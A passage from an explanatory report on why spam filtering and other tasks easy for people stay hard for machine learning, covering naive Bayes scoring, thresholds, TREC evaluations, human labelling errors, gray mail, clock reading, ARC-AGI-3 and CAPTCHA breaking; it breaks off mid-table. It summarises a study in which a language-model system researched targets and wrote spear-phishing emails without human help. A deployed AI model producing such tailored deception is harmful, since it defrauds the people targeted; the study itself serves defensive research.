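# Why spam filtering and other tasks easy for people remain hard for machine learning

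## How a spam filter works and how its accuracy is measured

A spam filter automatically sorts email into messages the recipient should see and messages that belong in a spam folder. Spam filtering is one of the oldest everyday uses of machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer. The filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, here spam or legitimate mail. Other classifiers read handwriting, name the objects in photographs or flag abusive posts. Like spam filters, many of them score very high in tests but, in use, make errors that a person would rarely make.

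*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a systematic review of the research, gives 0.999 or more as the typical value of a standard summary score for spam filters, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet fraudulent mail that a careful reader would reject still reaches inboxes. Part of the explanation is what a figure like 99.9% counts, and understanding that requires knowing how a filter reaches its result.

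### Learning from labelled mail

A spam filter first reduces each message to features, which are measurable properties such as the presence of a word, the sender's address or the number of capital letters. The simplest scheme, the "bag of words", records which words occur but not their order. A learning algorithm then trains on messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It sets numerical weights so that features typical of spam raise a message's score and features typical of legitimate mail lower it.

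A filter's accuracy on its training messages is weak evidence of its accuracy on new mail. Cormack demonstrates this with 18 messages from the archive of Enron, the energy company whose email became public after its collapse. On a graph of how often the company's name appears in a message's header against how often it appears in the body, one straight line separates the spam from the legitimate mail without error. On a larger sample from the same archive, no straight line does. Researchers therefore keep some of the labelled mail out of training and count errors only on this held-out test set. In a common variant, ten-fold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

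All of this assumes that the training and test messages are independent draws from the same source. Cormack points out that this cannot strictly hold for email, because the messages a filter will have to classify do not exist yet when it is trained. An early experiment suggests that the assumption can matter a lot. In 1998 Sahami and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a filter on messages from a collection, where it missed 1.7% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. They then trained the same method on everything one person had received over a period and tested it on the following week's mail. This time it missed 20% of the spam and blocked 1.7% of the legitimate messages. According to Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, the second test used only 222 messages, so those rates amount to about nine missed spams and three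 blocked legitimate messages. The 20% is therefore a rough figure, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

### From hand-written rules to learned weights

The first spam filters did not learn from examples but used rules that programmers wrote by hand. A few simple rules could catch much of the spam. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that did much to popularise the statistical approach, reports that a check for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months adding rules, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. Rules also fail in ways that programmers do not foresee. Cormack once wrote a rule to stop a flood of bounced messages from a spam campaign that had forged his address. It also blocked a foreign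 embassy's reply about a visa application, because the embassy had quoted his inquiry with his name removed.

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, made the rules less brittle by combining them into a score. It shipped with about 800 rules, each worth a number of points, and flagged a message if its total passed a limit, typically 5. But it was unclear how many points a given word should be worth, and Graham complained that nobody, including the developer, could say what such a score meant.

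Naive Bayes filters answer the question by counting. Suppose, with Cormack, that a training set holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and that the word "money" occurs in 100 of the first and 5 of the second. The word is 20 times as common in spam, and this number is its likelihood ratio. The absence of the word, by contrast, has a ratio of 900 to 995, which is close to 1 and tells the filter almost nothing, so many filters ignore absent words. To score a message, the filter multiplies the ratios of the words it contains:

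odds of spam = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Here LRᵢ is the probability of word *i* in spam divided by its probability in legitimate mail. The prior odds are the odds of spam before the filter examines a message, which equal the ratio of spam to legitimate mail. Odds convert to a probability as *p* = odds / (1 + odds).

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common in a mailbox, the prior odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. A message might contain four informative words. Three of them, "prize", "claim" and "transfer", have likelihood ratios of 10, 8 and 5. The fourth, "meeting", is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so its ratio is 1/4. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives 1 × 10 × 8 × 5 × 1/4 = 100, so the odds of spam are 100 to 1 and the probability is 100/101, about 99%. If there were one spam message for every nine legitimate ones, the same words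 would give odds of about 11 to 1 and a probability of 92%.

The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent pieces of evidence within each category, which they seldom are. A message that contains "sildenafil" is far more likely than others to contain "Viagra" too, whether it comes from a spammer or a pharmacist. If two words with a ratio of 10 always appear together, their combined ratio should be 10, but the formula multiplies them to get 100. The probabilities therefore tend to be too extreme. The classification is often still correct, because exaggerating the score of a message already on the correct side of the threshold doesn't move it to the other side.

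Graham's own filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each new message, it combined the probabilities for only the fifteen most informative words or other fragments of text, and it flagged the message if the result was above 0.9. To protect legitimate mail, he counted every occurrence of a word there twice. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) explains that he set the prior odds at even because the share of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour for any fixed figure to be useful. The counts revealed indicators he had not thought of, such as the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. In one atypical spam, "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each indicated spam with a probability of 0.99, while "shortest" and "mandatory" strongly indicated legitimate mail. All fifteen together gave a probability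 of 0.9027, or odds of a little over 9 to 1, which was only just enough to flag the message.

In one month, 4 of about 1,750 spams got through Graham's filter, and over a longer period he counted 5 false alarms in about 7,740 legitimate messages. He rightly distrusted the second figure, because the sample was small and he had left out several messages that were hard to label as spam or legitimate. Both figures also come from a filter trained and tested on one man's mail. A similar filter that Pantel and Lin described in 1998 caught only 92% of spam and flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham attributed the difference mainly to their decision to ignore message headers, and partly to their small training set of 626 messages.

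Later designs still weighed evidence but set the weights differently. Logistic regression sets all the weights jointly, so that when words usually appear together, the evidence they share isn't counted in full for each one. Support vector machines find the boundary between spam and legitimate mail that leaves the widest margin on either side. Compression filters build one statistical model of spam and another of legitimate mail, then classify each message according to which model encodes it in fewer bits.

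Filters also relied increasingly on evidence from outside the text. Cormack shows how SpamAssassin gave 10.2 points to a message with a link to "vvesternunion.biz", where two v's stand in for a w. The filter's Bayesian component put the probability of spam at 0.52 and added no points. Two public lists of web addresses already seen in spam added 7.1 points, and without them the message would have scored 3.1 and gone to the inbox. A person who noticed the two v's would have recognized the spam without a list. Large mail providers now combine both kinds of evidence on a much larger scale. Their filters use neural networks, which derive their own features from raw text and images, along with records of the reputation of senders, servers and links, and some also use language models.

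### Two kinds of error and a threshold

A spam filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags as spam, and the false positive rate is the share of all legitimate messages that it flags. A false negative is a spam message that the filter lets through, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it lets through. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, so it combines both kinds of error in one number.

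In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam tested several filters on the 49,086 messages that one person received in eight months. SpamAssassin, with its learning component switched on and every mistake corrected, flagged 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages (0.07%) and let through 605 of 40,048 spam messages (1.51%). Its overall accuracy was 98.76%, close to its accuracy on spam alone because four fifths of this person's mail was spam. The overall figure therefore does not reflect how rarely the filter blocked a legitimate message.

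A filter's threshold, the score above which it flags a message, largely determines whether it more often blocks legitimate messages or delivers spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues derive the threshold from how harmful each error is. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam message, the filter should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which is the same as a probability above λ/(1 + λ). They treat λ = 9 as reasonable when the sender of a blocked message can send it again, which gives a threshold of 0.9. When the system deletes blocked messages, they use λ = 999, which gives a threshold of 0.999. A message with spam odds of 100 to 1 would be blocked under the first policy and delivered under the second.

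Their test shows how much the choice matters. They used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spams. When both errors were weighted equally, the best version of their naive Bayes filter was 97.1% accurate, while delivering every message without a filter would be 83.4% accurate. The filter still missed about 17% of the spam. At λ = 999, the best version blocked no legitimate messages but caught only 63% of the spam, and this result held for only one of the feature counts they tried. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough for a system that deletes what it blocks.

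The choice of threshold is partly a matter of taste, so researchers often compare filters across all thresholds. They plot the share of spam caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

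In spam research, this area is typically 0.999, a score that is easy to mistake for accuracy. Cormack estimates that a filter with an area of 0.9992 misses 10% of spam when its threshold is strict enough to flag only one legitimate message in a thousand. The estimate assumes that the curve has a particular, commonly observed shape.

### The TREC spam track

For years researchers tested filters on different mail and with different measures, so their results were nearly impossible to compare. To make results comparable, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran a spam track from 2005 to 2007. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) describes the first round, which tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on four collections totalling 318,482 messages.

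The tests simulated a mailbox. Each filter received messages one at a time, in order, and returned a decision and a score for each. It was then given the correct answer, as though an attentive user had checked the message immediately, and could learn from it before the next message arrived. Three of the collections were the complete mail of individuals and stayed private, so their owners ran the tests on them. Participants themselves ran the tests on the public collection, which combined Enron's email with recent spam. The organisers had altered the spam so that it appeared to have been sent to the same recipients, and in the same period, as the Enron email.

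Labeling the mail also took a lot of work. In their own earlier study, Cormack and Lynam asked the recipient to recheck every message where a filter disagreed with the recorded label, and repeated this until nothing changed. This process would have missed a wrong label if every filter agreed with it.

The filters' results on the public collection depend heavily on the threshold. The last column of the table gives the share of spam each filter would have missed with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of legitimate mail.

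| Filter | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed | Spam missed at 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| ijsSPAM2 (compression) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| DSPAM | 1.04% | 0.99% | 88.8% |

Most of the difference between Bogofilter and CRM114 in the first two columns came from their settings, which were cautious for Bogofilter and aggressive for CRM114. At the same false positive rate, they perform almost equally well. DSPAM classified about 99% of each kind of mail correctly, but it would have missed almost nine in ten spams if it had been set to misclassify only one legitimate message in a thousand. These figures are for filters from twenty years ago, but a filter's accuracy at one setting can still be a poor guide to its accuracy at another.

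Over its three years the track used ten collections with 721,461 messages, and the scores rose. The best filter on the public collection of 2007 left only 0.006% of the area above its curve. The least realistic part of the design was that filters received the correct answer immediately after every message, and the organisers later tested how much this helped. In 2006 they delayed the answers, and performance generally fell. In 2007 they gave answers for only some of the recipients, and performance fell markedly. Cormack and Lynam had already found that a filter that doesn't learn gets worse over time. SpamAssassin's hand-written rules, run without any learning, missed 7.7% of spam at the start of their eight months and 11.4% at the end.

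### What makes a message spam

All these error rates presuppose that messages have been correctly labeled. Cormack defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender intends to deliver to "an indiscriminate target", despite any measures to prevent its delivery. None of these conditions is a property of the text. Whether a message is unwanted depends on the recipient, and whether the target is indiscriminate depends on whom else the sender wrote to and why. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had similarly observed that mass mailing, rather than content, makes a message spam. They suggest that filters that read content work anyway because the language of spam forms a distinctive genre and its topics are rare in ordinary mail. The words are therefore usually good evidence for the label, but two identical texts can deserve different labels.

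Both kinds of error that Graham's filter made illustrate this. One of the four spams that got past it was a friendly note from someone who had finally finished a homepage and wanted him to look at it. The message was spam only because the page it linked to advertised a pornographic site. Two of his false alarms were newsletters he had never asked for. He counted them as legitimate because he had not been deleting such mail as spam, but another reader might well have labelled them spam. People disagree about perhaps 3% of messages, by the estimate in Cormack's review. Cormack's definition of spam also excludes some mail that most people would want stopped. A fraudulent message written for one particular victim is not indiscriminate, so it is not spam under that definition, and a filter that delivers it has made no error.

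Most studies treated spam filtering as a static problem of sorting texts. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, argued that this covers only part of the task. By "in vivo" he meant filtering on a live account, where mail arrives over time and a particular person reads it. The share of spam in such an account changes over time. Fawcett combined another person's archive of a year's spam with the legitimate mail he had saved himself that year, and found that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. This combined mailbox was artificial, but in another man's record of one month of real mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%.

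The seriousness of errors also varies, and only the user knows it. Fawcett calculated that if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the swing from 32% to 90% covers nearly half of the conditions under which one might compare filters. Which filter is better may change within that range. The content of spam changes too. In April 2003, advertisements for playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men filled mailboxes. The wave soon subsided, and the words peculiar to it then lost most of their value as evidence of spam. Some senders also study the filters and rewrite their messages to get past them.

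Fawcett gave these features as reasons for researchers to study spam filtering, since other fields with the same features, such as fraud detection, rarely have data that anyone can share. A fixed test leaves out these same features. TREC did more than most tests to include them by using real mail in its original order, but the messages were recorded beforehand, so senders could not see how the competing filters had scored a message and try again with different wording.

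People tend to use the word "accuracy" for both benchmark accuracy and robust judgement. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed, labelled test set. Robust judgement is the ability to stay correct when inputs are unfamiliar, have changed over time, or were chosen to deceive. A benchmark test can be large, careful and honestly reported and still leave robust judgement almost unmeasured. A reader needs robust judgement when a message from "vvesternunion.biz" asks for bank details.

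## How people and machines compare on tasks people find easy

Most people would expect to do better than a spam filter on a message like the one from "vvesternunion.biz". The figure usually cited to support this is 99.84%, which comes from one man's test of himself but has circulated online for years as human accuracy at sorting spam.

### How accurately people sort spam

Bill Yerazunis, who wrote the CRM114 spam filter, sorted the same 1,900 messages by hand twice and found three errors in his own classifications, which gives an accuracy of 99.84%. A blog post, *The ‘humans are 99.84% accurate’ figure*, traces the number to an email in which he described the exercise, and lists several objections: he was the only subject, the mail was his own, he had already seen it, and he checked his own classifications. The post also points out that 1,900 messages at 20 seconds each would take more than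 ten hours, so a person who gave one message full attention might do better. Sorting the same mail twice also measures consistency more than correctness, because a fraudulent message that fooled Yerazunis both times would have counted as a right answer.

Larger samples show lower human accuracy. Each day, Microsoft's Hotmail service sent more than 100,000 volunteers a copy of a message addressed to them and asked whether it was good or spam. In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) estimated that "very roughly" 3% of the answers were errors, about twenty times Yerazunis's rate. Some volunteers made indisputable errors, labelling a virus or a fraudulent message as good. Others accepted as personal a flirtatious note that had gone to many thousands of people. All of them were judging their own mail, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the mistakes.

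*SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a public experiment that put people and filters on the same messages. A website asked visitors to check the labels of the 92,189 messages in the TREC public collection. Visitors saw each message as Microsoft Outlook would display it, could also read the raw text, and chose between spam, ham (slang for legitimate mail) and "not sure". After about 207,000 votes, the voters agreed with the official label on roughly 92% of the 81,013 messages they had reached. A single voter disagreed with the label on 1,894 messages, the votes were tied on 2,992, and the combined votes of several people contradicted the label on 1,618.

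From these early results, Graham-Cumming estimated human accuracy at around 98%, below the 99.46% he had found in a previous public test. His 2% error rate matches the share of messages in the last group, the 1,618 on which several voters went against the official label. A single voter is less accurate. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) drew two votes at random for each of the 80,476 messages that had at least two. The two votes disagreed on 10% of the messages, and each differed from the official labels on 6.9%. If two voters make independent mistakes at the same rate, 10% disagreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time. Cormack and Kołcz estimated 5.2%.

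Voters mistook legitimate mail for spam more often than the reverse, and this is the error filter designers try hardest to avoid. Measured against the official labels, voters in the first set of votes marked 3,596 of 34,208 legitimate messages as spam (10.5%) and 1,939 of 46,268 spam messages as legitimate (4.2%). The four filters compared in the previous section flagged between 0.01% and 2.56% of the legitimate mail in the same collection. Graham-Cumming found that voters often rejected genuine electronic greeting cards and a genuine US Airways advertisement, while many accepted a fraudulent message that claimed to come from PayPal.

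The comparison is partly unfair to the voters. They were strangers reading mail sent to Enron employees, and nobody could tell from the text whether a particular employee had asked for an airline's offers. The filters had also received the correct answer after every earlier message. Still, the voters saw everything a content filter sees, and they found the task harder than this report's premise implies.

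### Mistakes and differences of taste

Some of the disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than mistakes. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) uses the term "gray mail" for messages that one person could reasonably want and another reasonably reject, such as newsletters and advertisements from real companies. The paper cites a survey which estimated that two thirds of email users like to receive unsolicited advertising from firms they have already bought from, while one third consider it spam. A person's preferences may also change, and many users who tire of a newsletter report it as spam instead of unsubscribing.

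The Hotmail data showed how hard it is to tell differences in taste from mistakes. When many people received the same message, 20%, 50% or 80% of them might call it spam. Some may have been tricked, and others may have signed up for a newsletter that the rest never requested, but it is impossible to tell from the labels alone why they disagreed.

To find gray mail automatically, Yih and colleagues grouped near-identical messages into campaigns and looked for campaigns of more than ten messages in which 20% to 80% were labeled spam. A detector trained on these campaigns was the most precise over most of the range they tested. A filter's uncertainty was a poor guide, because a score near 0.5 could mean either that people disagreed about the message or that the filter had almost classified obvious spam as legitimate. Training separate filters for gray mail and for other mail reduced missed spam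 by roughly 2% to 6% at low false positive rates.

That gain is small, and any shared filter can gain only a limited amount this way. If two people receive the same text but want it handled differently, a filter that treats it the same way for both must be wrong for one of them. Chang, Yih and McCann therefore conclude in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* that even an optimal filter will do badly on gray mail unless it accounts for each user's preferences.

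### How a filter can be more accurate than the people who train it

Filters learn from labelled messages and researchers test them against labelled messages, so wrong labels affect both training and testing. In testing, they can completely hide how good a filter is. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how many of its mistakes match those in the labels. A filter with twice the true error rate would appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

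Randomly scattered errors in the training labels do less harm than one might expect. In the earlier example, "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spams and 5 of 1,000 legitimate messages, so it is 20 times as common in spam. If people mislabel a random 5% of each group, the word will occur in about 95 of the messages labelled spam and about 10 of those labelled legitimate, and the ratio will fall from 20 to about 10. The word is then weaker evidence of spam, but it is still evidence of spam, and the filter applies it consistently to every message, as a tired person might not.

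Cormack and Kołcz tested this by training filters on one set of SpamOrHam votes. Their best filter was a support vector machine set to allow some training labels to be ignored if they did not fit the general pattern. With its original setting, the same program put much more weight on fitting every label, including the wrong ones. The table compares both versions with the voters, with each filter's threshold adjusted so that it made both kinds of error at the same rate.

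| Source of the verdicts | Differs from official labels | Differs from a second voter |
|---|---|---|
| One voter per message | 6.9% | 10% |
| Filter with the tolerant setting | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Same filter with the strict setting | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| Official labels | – | 6.9% |

The tolerant filter learned only from voters' labels but agreed with the official labels far more often than the voters did. Cormack and Kołcz asked whether it was also more accurate than the official labels. To compare two sets of labels, they took the messages on which the two differed and checked which set a third, independent set agreed with more often. The third set can contain many errors, as long as it is right more often than wrong. A second voter agreed with the official label in 4,068 of the 5,535 cases where it differed from the first voter's label, but agreed more often with the filter where the filter and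 the official label differed.

This last result depends on which labels are treated as correct. Cormack and Kołcz used the majority opinion of the population the voters came from. That population had a somewhat broader idea of spam than the TREC organisers, applying the label to 59.6% of the messages, compared with 57.5% in the official labels. A filter trained on the voters' labels would learn this broader definition, which would improve its score relative to the official labels even if it were no better at judging individual messages. The finding that the filter beats an individual voter is firmer because it also holds when the organisers' labels are treated as correct. It still calls for some caution, because the organisers used filters to find the labels that needed checking.

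The result also held when recipients labelled their own mail, in a second collection of 198,574 messages from a large mail provider. When Cormack and Kołcz replaced the recipients' labels with the combined classifications of several filters, the measured error of one of the better filters fell from 6.0% to 2.6%. They took this as a sign that recipients made random mistakes at about the same rate as in SpamOrHam. Part of the drop could equally be due to gray mail, since combined classifications cannot reflect each recipient's taste.

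The premise that people find spam easy needs qualifying. With plenty of recent examples, a good filter makes fewer errors on ordinary mail than a person sorting many messages. However, these tests all used recorded mail, and none separately measured errors on messages written to deceive one particular reader.

### People facing phishing mail

Phishing mail imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access to a computer. Researchers usually measure how well people resist it by sending harmless imitations and counting how many recipients click the link. Unlike people asked to sort messages, they are busy with other things and have no reason to expect a test.

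For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The failure rate varied widely with the pretext. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Employees who had received training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who had not. A single figure for "human accuracy on phishing" would therefore depend more on the choice of message than on the people.

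Phishing messages written for one person are even harder to spot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups. In the group that received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% in the group whose messages human experts had tailored to each recipient. A system built on language models searched the web for information about each target and wrote the third group's messages without human help, and 54% of that group clicked. In the fourth group, where a person checked the same system's work, 56% clicked. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a result by about four points, so the last three figures are indistinguishable, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them and 12%.

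The same researchers asked language models to judge whether messages were suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024, detected well over 90% of the phishing mail, including some messages that people had thought harmless, and raised few false alarms. The model had an advantage over the recipients because the question alerted it to possible fraud. A fair comparison would require asking people the same question about the same messages, or having the model handle a mailbox without warning. Even so, it is hard to keep assuming that people are simply better at detecting bad intent.

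### Reading an analogue clock

Clock reading allows a cleaner comparison, because the right answer does not depend on anyone's preferences and nobody is trying to deceive the reader. ClockBench, which Alek Safar published in September 2025, consists of 180 pictures of analogue clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored faces or unusual hands. Each clock comes with a question about the time it shows and three further questions, such as what it would show if one hand moved by a given amount.

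Five people averaged 89.1% on reading the time from analog clocks, while the best of eleven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. When people were wrong, they were typically off by about three minutes, as happens when someone misjudges the angle of a hand. When the best model was wrong, it was typically off by an hour, and weaker models were off by more.

When a model read the clock correctly, it usually answered the follow-up questions correctly too. The difficulty therefore lay in working out the positions of the hands from the picture rather than in the arithmetic, which many schoolchildren find harder. A plausible reason is that pictures of clocks on the web rarely come with the time written beside them, and many product photographs show the same time, about ten past ten. ClockBench does not test this explanation.

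The gap narrowed quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April, reports a score of 50.1% for the best model, nearly four times the score of seven months earlier but still almost forty points below the human average. That average is approximate because it comes from only five people, but no reasonable error in it would close the gap.

### Puzzles without instructions

A model might improve at reading clocks just by training on more clocks. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes that kind of preparation harder. Its small turn-based games, played on a coloured grid, come without instructions. A player must experiment to learn what each action does, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns very little.

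People have solved every game in the set without training, though any one person might well fail at some of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the set was released. In September 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. All models use the same standard harness, so their scores with it can be compared directly.

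On the same day, the same model, unchanged, scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game. Much of the remaining 37 points appears to have depended on keeping track of what had already happened, more than on working out the rules. People keep track without noticing that it is a separate part of the task. A comparison between a model and a person can therefore depend a good deal on the harness the model is given.

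### CAPTCHAs

The longest record of people and machines competing on tasks people find easy comes from CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, proposed basing these tests on problems that most people can solve and current programs cannot. They argued that websites could use a test to tell people from programs until someone wrote a program that passed it, which would be an advance in artificial intelligence. The early tests showed distorted letters on a cluttered background.

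Programs soon learned to solve text CAPTCHAs. In 2003, Mori and Malik's program, described in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, read one widely used type correctly 92% of the time. Two years later, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues found in *Computers Beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading Based Human Interaction Proofs* that programs already recognised isolated distorted letters better than people did. Programs were still bad at working out where one letter stopped and the next began, so designers pushed the letters together. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2013), Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, then at Google, describe a neural network that learned to read house numbers without separating the digits first. It transcribed the hardest category of Google's own text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy.

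People were never as good at solving CAPTCHAs as they needed to be for the tests to work well. The SpamOrHam site used a CAPTCHA to block automated voting, and Graham-Cumming reports that visitors misread about 20% of the images, mainly because they could not tell an *i* from an *l* on the blurred background. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs, and accuracy on distorted text ranged from 50% to 84% depending on the setting. Every increase in difficulty meant to stop programs also made the tests harder for people, and programs eventually handled the added difficulty better than people did.

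Later CAPTCHAs ask visitors to pick out the photographs that contain an object such as a bus or a traffic light. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) adapted an ordinary object-recognition model and solved all of Google's challenges of this type, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier attempts. They also found that Google's system relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history to distinguish people from bots. Mail providers had similarly begun to consider a sender's reputation as well as the words of a message.

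### Why effortless does not mean simple

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Seeing and moving rely on abilities refined over hundreds of millions of years, and people are mostly unaware of how these abilities work. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because the brain has had little time to become good at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

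The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A person recognises a face among thousands but cannot state the rule they use. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the consequence for automation, which is that programmers cannot write down a rule that people cannot state. Cormack remarks that the typical user's working definition of spam is no more formal than "I know it when I see it", and the programmers who wrote the first filters ran into this difficulty.

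The clock results fit Moravec's account well, because the models in 2025 could do the part that feels like thinking but failed at the part that feels like just looking. Children have to learn to read clocks at school, but those lessons build on an evolved ability to pick out thin shapes and judge their angles.

CAPTCHAs fit Moravec's paradox less well. Reading distorted letters is clearly a perceptual task, yet machines overtook people at it within about a decade of the first serious attempts. The paradox can still hold if it describes how difficult a skill is to build, not a limit on what machines can do. This is probably the best reading of Moravec, who expected machines to catch up. But on this reading, the paradox no longer predicts which tasks will remain hard to automate once data and computing power are plentiful.

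Polanyi's paradox has a similar problem, because machine learning gets around it. People don't have to state the rule for spam if they can label enough messages, because a filter can learn from the labels a rule that none of the labellers could have put into words. But the filter learns whatever rule best predicts those labels in that mail, which may not be the one the labellers had in mind. A weaker form of the paradox therefore remains, because people who cannot state the rule also cannot easily check whether the machine has learned the right one.

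ARC-AGI-3 at first seemed to be the strongest support for both accounts, because it gives a model neither a stated rule nor labelled examples of the game it has to play. The March scores could have been used to argue that people have a tacit skill for exploring the unfamiliar that machines lack, but that argument was much weaker six months later. The pattern of tasks being easy for people and hard for machines may also be less regular than it looks, because people seldom remark on the many tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. The two paradoxes hold up as explanations of why nobody should assume a task is simple because people find it easy, but they have done poorly as forecasts.

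### Where people have an advantage over a filter

People are commonly said to have four advantages over a spam filter, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is the ability to read disguised text. Cormack describes spam whose wording a person can read but which looks harmless to a program, and says people can often recognise such tricks as typical of spam, but he gives no measurements. Distorted letters in general have been tested many times. People read them better than machines did in the early 2000s, and machines have done better since. A filter that processes only a message's character codes is still at a disadvantage when two v's replace a w, but this is because of the input it receives, and a program that processed the message as displayed would not have the same disadvantage.

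People can also infer intent by asking what the sender of a message wants from them. The phishing experiments measured how often they do this with a full inbox, and more than half the recipients of tailored messages clicked. In the only available comparison, a language model asked about intent did better than people. People plausibly have an advantage over filters that only weigh words, but an advantage over filters that use language models is doubtful.

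People's best-supported advantage is knowledge from outside the message. When Cormack's hand-written rule blocked an embassy's reply to his visa inquiry, he could recognise the reply as genuine because he remembered writing to the embassy. Yih, Goodman and Hulten asked Hotmail users about their own mail for the same reason, to obtain judgements "that only they can make". This knowledge is indispensable for gray mail, because identical messages call for different verdicts depending on the recipient. None of these studies measured how much it improves accuracy. As expected, recipients had a lower error rate, roughly 3% on the Hotmail messages compared with roughly 5% for strangers on the SpamOrHam ones, but the two groups judged different mail by different standards.

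The last ability is noticing that something is odd without having seen the trick before. This has been measured to some extent in image recognition, where people keep most of their accuracy on newly collected photographs and are hard to mislead with small alterations to a picture. For email, this ability is only plausible. A treasurer may stop at a payment request because the director never writes on a Sunday, a habit that a filter trained on other people's mail would not have learned. But the hospital employees who received the vacation notice also had the chance to find it odd, and nearly a third of them clicked on the link.

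## What classifiers learn in place of the intended concept

A filter can learn a different rule from the one its labellers had in mind, because training only measures how closely its answers match the labels. The filter can learn any pattern that improves the match, whether or not that pattern reflects what the labels mean.

### What training rewards

For each training example, the learning algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. It then sets the weights to make the average loss as small as it can:

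average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is the features of message *i*, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. A feature gains weight if it lowers this average, even if it has nothing to do with why a message deserves its label.

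A small invented data set shows what can go wrong. Suppose a filter trains on 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages and has two features. The first is whether strangers on the same mail system received the same text. This is close to what makes a message spam, but it is an imperfect measure because the filter sees only some mailboxes and newsletters also go to many people. The second is whether the message contains bright red text, which Graham found to be a very good sign of spam.

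| Feature | Spam that has it | Legitimate mail that has it | Likelihood ratio | Error rate if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text sent to strangers | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 9 | 10% |
| Bright red text | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 24 | 4% |

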